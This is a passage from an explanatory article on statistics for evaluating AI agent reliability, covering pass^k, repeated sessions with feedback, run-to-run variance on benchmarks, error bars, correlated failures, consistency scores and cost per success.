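Real agents fall between these extremes. In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of runs and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

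In the newer results from Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 was nine points behind Claude Opus 5 in average success, at 57.4%, but 30 points behind in pass^20, at 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its results were mixed on 78% of the tasks.

Pass@k can also miss an improvement that users would notice. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on this kind of task. Average success rose by 4 to 15 points across the five business areas, and pass^k also appeared to rise, but pass@5 showed no statistically significant change. The training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

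### Sessions with feedback

Pass^k was a natural choice for customer service, where an agent usually gets one chance with each customer. For that reason, Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failure and tries again. A coding agent often gets another chance, but pass^k based on first attempts doesn't count its successes on later ones.

The two ideas fit together if each run is a whole session. The agent starts from a clean copy of the project, gets feedback after each failed attempt, and has up to K turns to produce a program that passes. The evaluator then repeats the session and asks how often k sessions all succeed. For one task, using the conditional success rates h_t from earlier sections:

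chance that k sessions all succeed within K turns = [1 − ∏(1 − h_t)]^k, for t from 1 to K

This metric equals Seq@K when k = 1 and the pass^k of first attempts when K = 1. The evaluator estimates it by counting the sessions that succeeded within K turns and using that count as c in the formula above.

In the earlier comparison of sampling and revising, the invented model A had a 0.5 chance of success on its first attempt and 0.1 on each revision, while the invented model B had 0.3 and 0.6.

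| Chance that four sessions all succeed | One turn each | Up to three turns each |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Model B | 0.8% | 62.2% |

Model A is more dependable than the other model when neither gets feedback, but much less dependable when both do. The sessions need to be independent, but the attempts within them do not, as with Zhai and colleagues' PASS@(k,T).

### How much a score changes from run to run

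Repeated runs also show how far to trust a single score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of 12 configurations, which combined three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. The best and worst of a configuration's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B in one harness averaged 23.9%, with scores ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%.

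Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely continuation, didn't remove the variation. Small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can still change a word, and later steps build on that change. Two runs on one Django task were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other searched the whole directory. The run that searched a single file put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

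The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If two equally good agents each ran the benchmark once, they would therefore differ by three points or more about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

- 5 points: 2 runs
- 2 points: 9 runs
- 1 point: 36 runs

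A gain of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of progress when each agent was run only once. Yet papers and leaderboards typically run each task once, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. Some leaderboards average three to five runs, which helps but is still too few to reliably detect a one-point difference on a benchmark of this size. With 100 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would increase to about 3.4 points.

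### How wide the error bar should be

More runs make a score more precise for the tasks in the benchmark, but they don't show how the agent would do on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N runs of each:

variance of the average = (V + W/N) / M

V is the variance of the true success rate p across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the randomness between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

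In their simulated example, an agent succeeds in 48% of 400 runs, made up of 20 runs at each of 20 tasks. There are three possible standard errors:

- 2.0 points, if the question is only how the agent does on these 20 tasks.
- 7.3 points, if the 20 tasks stand for a larger population of similar tasks.
- 2.5 points, if the evaluator treats the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks.

The last is a mistake, and it makes the margin of error about 2.9 times too small for any claim about tasks in general. The correct 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 63%, not 43% to 53%.

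The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed number of runs among tasks. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in this simulation, 400 runs give an expected standard error of 6.8 points with 20 tasks, 3.5 with 100 tasks and 2.5 with 400. Running many tasks once each is therefore best for estimating average success. But pass^k needs at least k runs of every task, so an evaluator who wants both has to use fewer tasks and accept a less precise average.

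A perfect record on one task is weak evidence that an agent will succeed every time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run will pass ten runs out of ten about 35% of the time. Its estimated pass^8 would then be 100% with an estimated error of zero, although the true value is 43%.

### Runs that fail together

All these formulas assume that the runs of a task don't share a hidden cause of success or failure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives that if p varies with a shared condition, the chance that all k runs succeed is at least as high as the formula for independent runs predicts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is no higher than predicted.

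Suppose an agent has to download packages from a server that is slow one day in five. The agent succeeds 95% of the time when the server is fast and 20% of the time when it is slow, for an average of 80%.

| Five runs | All succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| On five separate days | 32.8% | Over 99.9% |
| All on the same day | 61.9% | 93.4% |

Doing all five runs in one afternoon will, on average, make an agent look more dependable than spreading them over a week. Either schedule is acceptable, but the test should match how people will use the agent. Retries also help less than pass@k suggests when the cause of the first failure remains.

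*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes subtracting (average success rate)^k from the measured pass^k and treating a large positive gap as a sign of hidden correlation. On a whole benchmark, however, differences in difficulty between tasks produce the same gap, as with GPT-4o on τ-bench, where the measured pass^k is 25% and (average success rate)^k is 2%. For a single task with one batch of runs, the gap can't be positive, because the counting formula never gives more than (c/n)^k. Finding a shared cause requires running several batches of the same task on different days or machines and checking whether the failures cluster. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tested its methods only on simulated and controlled data, and Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent runs to future work.

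### Princeton's consistency scores

A Princeton group measures consistency separately from success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency as the average over tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that passes half the time scores 0. A task that passes 80% of the time scores only 0.36.

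The figures below, from June 2026, come from three pages of the Princeton group's dashboard: *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. They cover the 26 airline tasks without known errors. The paper describes five runs per task, but these scores are exactly what three runs would produce, so the last two columns are based on three.

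| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 | 18 or 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 | 1 to 3 |

Claude 3 Haiku scores nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on consistency because it fails most tasks every time. Consistency helps predict what an agent will do only when it is read alongside the agent's success rate. Unlike consistency, pass^k gives no credit for failing a task every time.

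The differences in consistency are also tiny, since each row in the table differs from the next by a single task. Running each task only three times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0, but with three runs it would score 0.33 on average, because a quarter of the time it would either pass all three or fail all three.

Across 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability. Their measure combines consistency with how well agents predict their own success and how well they cope with changed conditions, such as a reworded request. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its usual success rate when the wording changed, while GPT-5.5 lost nothing. Pass^k repeats the same prompt, so it would miss GPT-5.2's sensitivity to wording.

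### Cost per success

None of these measures includes what the runs cost. A simple way to add it is:

cost per success = total spending / number of successes

Total spending includes failed runs and the time people spend reviewing results. For sessions with feedback, it also includes the longer prompts of later turns and the time users spend on corrections. In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o cost $0.38 per run and succeeded 61% of the time, so each success cost about $0.62 before any review.

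Suppose a team gives 100 coding tasks to each of two agents. The stronger one completes 80 at $6 per run, and the cheaper one completes 60 at $1.50 per run.

| Review cost per run | Stronger agent, per success | Cheaper agent, per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| $5 | $13.75 | $10.83 |
| $20 | $32.50 | $35.83 |

The stronger agent succeeds more often, but the cheaper agent costs less per success, even with $5 of review per run. If review costs more than $12 per run, the stronger agent costs less per success, because the cheaper agent has more failed runs for someone to review.

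It's hard to reduce review by checking only the runs that look wrong. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a language model annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their work, so using one also takes that person's time.

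Cost per success also leaves out the cost of completing unfinished tasks. If a developer completes each one for $50 and each review costs $5, all 100 tasks cost $2,100 with the stronger agent and $2,650 with the cheaper one.

Whether a retry is worth paying for depends on whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time. Running the cheaper agent again on its 40 failed tasks would cost $260 with review. If it has a 60% chance of success on every task, it would finish 24 more, and the total cost would fall to $1,710. If the same 40 tasks fail every time, the total cost would rise to $2,910.
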